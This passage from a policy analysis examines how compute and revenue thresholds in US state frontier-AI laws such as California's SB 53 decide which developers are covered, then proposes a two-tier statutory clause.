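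A Michigan bill, HB 4668, does surprisingly well on the same cases. As CSIS describes it, the bill covers a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million for all its models in the past 12 months. At the price used earlier, $144 million for 10^26 operations, the open-weight developer's model cost about $115 million, so the bill covers that developer as well as the leading laboratory and the newcomer. The conglomerate's model cost about $29 million, so the bill leaves the conglomerate out unless its other models bring the total above $100 million. CSIS thinks legislators may drop coverage of cheaper models, as New York's did.

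### Changing one fact at a time

A rule can work on the original cases and fail when one of them changes slightly. Suppose the law counts the computation used to train the original model as well as the small firm's own. The small firm's total is then 8.1 × 10^25, so the 10^25 rule covers it. But if the retailer uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune the same open-weight model on its returns policy, its total is just over 8 × 10^25, and it needs a certificate too. Counting the original model's computation could therefore bring in thousands of ordinary businesses along with the one dangerous firm.

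This could matter under SB 53, which also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning. JD Supra advises companies to add up the compute of every model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified". However, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the law applies only to someone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company that slightly adjusts someone else's model can argue that it did neither.

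The drafter should also include example companies just below each threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern about a "regulatory cliff", where developers keep their compute just below 10^26 operations or structure their business to keep revenue under $500 million. If the newcomer trained its model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, the third rule would no longer cover it, although its model would still be dangerous.

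This kind of test would help with California's November recommendations, whose scope is still unsettled. The baseline standards would cover five of the six examples as the Governor of California words them, or all six if using AI is enough. They might cover only the leading laboratory and perhaps one or two others as UA.News describes them. The recommendations also propose letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model, with a court reviewing the order afterwards. The open-weight developer could carry out such an order only on the copies it runs itself.

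### Which companies the state laws cover

Published counts of real companies and models conflict.

| Source | Date | Models above 10^26 operations | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | After SB 53 became law in September 2025 | None | Five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
| Singer and Phillips-Robins | October 2025 | A few, including models from OpenAI and xAI | No number given |
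| CSIS | May 2026 | Three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 | xAI and OpenAI |
| Mondaq | July 2026 | A handful | No number given |

Brookings is almost certainly wrong to place the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 already had 33 models at or above 10^25, all within a factor of ten of the threshold. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which is above 10^26 on the estimates CSIS cites.

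Brookings' two numbers are also inconsistent. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only by training, or starting to train, a model above the compute threshold, so if there were no such models or training runs, the law would cover nobody. Brookings seems to treat revenue above $500 million as enough on its own, although the law requires both the revenue and the training. That would explain why its list resembles a list of big AI companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for Carnegie, used outside estimates of training compute and expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon.

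CSIS probably counts too few companies because it relies on Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute. If a developer publishes too little for an estimate, its model is missing from the list, even if training it took far more than 10^26 operations. CSIS's figure of about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is also lower than Epoch's 2025 count would suggest, probably because CSIS used a narrower list.

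By November 2026, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was still xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, or they may have found cheaper ways to improve their models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies invested heavily in more efficient algorithms, and that reviewers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A compute threshold might therefore cover Grok 4 but miss an equally capable model from a rival.

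Companies' published compliance documents are better evidence of whether the laws apply to them than the lack of a compute estimate. OpenAI has released a governance framework that, according to Mondaq, is designed to align with all three state laws. Anthropic published its own compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. A company could publish a framework as a precaution, but doing so would be strange if it were sure that the law didn't apply.

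In late 2026, the state definitions therefore almost certainly cover OpenAI and xAI, probably cover Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and plausibly cover Meta. Microsoft is harder to judge because its revenue is very large, but no public estimate puts a Microsoft model above 10^26 training operations. That makes four to six companies, consistent with the "handful" in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The list may be longer by 2028, when Illinois's main duties start.

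Almost a year after SB 53 took effect, outsiders still have to guess which companies it covers. A regulator with the power to demand compute figures could settle the question by writing to about eight companies. Ziosi and colleagues still list the choice of which companies to cover among California's open design decisions.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Other developers may be too close behind the leading companies for a rule to cover only the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose parameters developers keep private, by four months. The gap was slightly smaller in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a larger gap for hacking, six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model on its index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer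 Z.ai.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in March 2027. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model will have that ability by about October. If the open-weight model's developer first passed $500 million of revenue in 2027, it could not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. In Illinois, it would then have 90 days to hire an auditor. By the end of those 90 days, people could have been downloading the model for about half a year.

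Z.ai might never come into scope. It said its earlier GLM-5 model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below 10^25 and less than a tenth of the state threshold. GLM-5.3 may have used more, but Z.ai's 2025 revenue was also far below $500 million.

The gap doesn't lead directly to harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than in June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a leading model. That is reassuring, although the period is short and a survey of adults would miss many attacks on companies. Even six months can also be useful if defenders use the closed models during that time to find and fix weaknesses.

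Certifying only the leading closed developers is still worthwhile, since they usually handle new abilities first and some of the worst incidents have happened in their own tests. But it can't keep those abilities from uncovered developers for long. The regulator could check its scope rule by measuring how long the best model from an uncovered developer takes to match the best from a covered one. If that takes less than the roughly 11 months certification might need, a regulator that waits for the match will always be late, so it should lower the threshold or designate developers earlier.

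### A sample clause

A two-tier rule can cover most of these cases without requiring a full certificate from every developer. Other sections of the law would define how to count operations and money.

1. A developer must hold a full safety management certificate before it starts to train a general-purpose model, if the run will use more than 10^25 operations or take the model past that total, and if the developer and its affiliates (a) earned more than $500 million from AI in the past 36 months, or (b) spent more than $1 billion on AI research in that period or have committed to spend that much in the next 12 months.
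2. Any other developer must register with the regulator, and report tests for dangerous abilities before anyone uses the model for real work, if it (a) carries out such a training run, or (b) deliberately weakens the safeguards of a model above 10^25 operations or adds a dangerous ability to it.
3. The regulator may require a full certificate from any developer whose model shows a dangerous ability under published test conditions, after giving written reasons and a chance to reply.
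4. These duties last for as long as the developer holds the model.
5. Every year, the regulator must publish how this clause applies to a set of example developers, and recommend any changes.

The phrase "before it starts to train" means the developer must have its safety management system in place in time for internal testing. The threshold of 10^25 covers the open-weight developer, which a threshold of 10^26 would miss. The phrase "take the model past that total" covers a company that finishes a model someone else began, but not a retailer that makes a small change to a model already over the threshold.

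The words "from AI" exclude the conglomerate's other $99.9 billion of revenue. Over 36 months, the conglomerate earns $300 million from AI and spends $600 million on AI research, so it only has to register and test. The open-weight developer earns $900 million over the same period and needs a full certificate, which seems right because it can't recall its models. The word "or" extends the rule to the newcomer, and "committed to spend" makes the rule apply in the newcomer's first year, before it has three years of accounts.

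The second tier also gives the regulator the compute figures that outsiders now have to guess. This tier will probably grow quickly. If each developer had two to four of the 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list, between 8 and 17 companies had already passed 10^25 FLOP by then. The first tier's financial tests limit the number of full audits.

"Deliberately" matters because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The clause doesn't name any technique for building small but powerful models. New York's legislators included distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, then removed them. CSIS points out that developers could produce equally worrying models by other methods, and a rule about distillation would miss those models.

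The third paragraph of the draft rule covers developers like Z.ai if their models turn out to be dangerous despite using less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The fourth stops a developer from leaving the scheme just because its revenue falls.

According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds in federal and international rules in its yearly review, as well as the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A list of example developers would let legislators see at a glance who would enter or leave the scheme under each proposed change.

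The clause still handles the small cyber firm badly. An honest firm would register and report that its model is good at breaking into computers, because it sells that ability to companies testing their own defences. The regulator could then require a full certificate that costs 40% of the firm's revenue. A lighter certificate covering only secure storage, customer checks and incident reports would be more reasonable, though someone would have to write a standard for it. A dishonest firm wouldn't register. Its training run would cost about $1.4 million, small enough to go unnoticed among a cloud company's ordinary jobs, and the regulator might first hear of the model after someone had used it in an attack.
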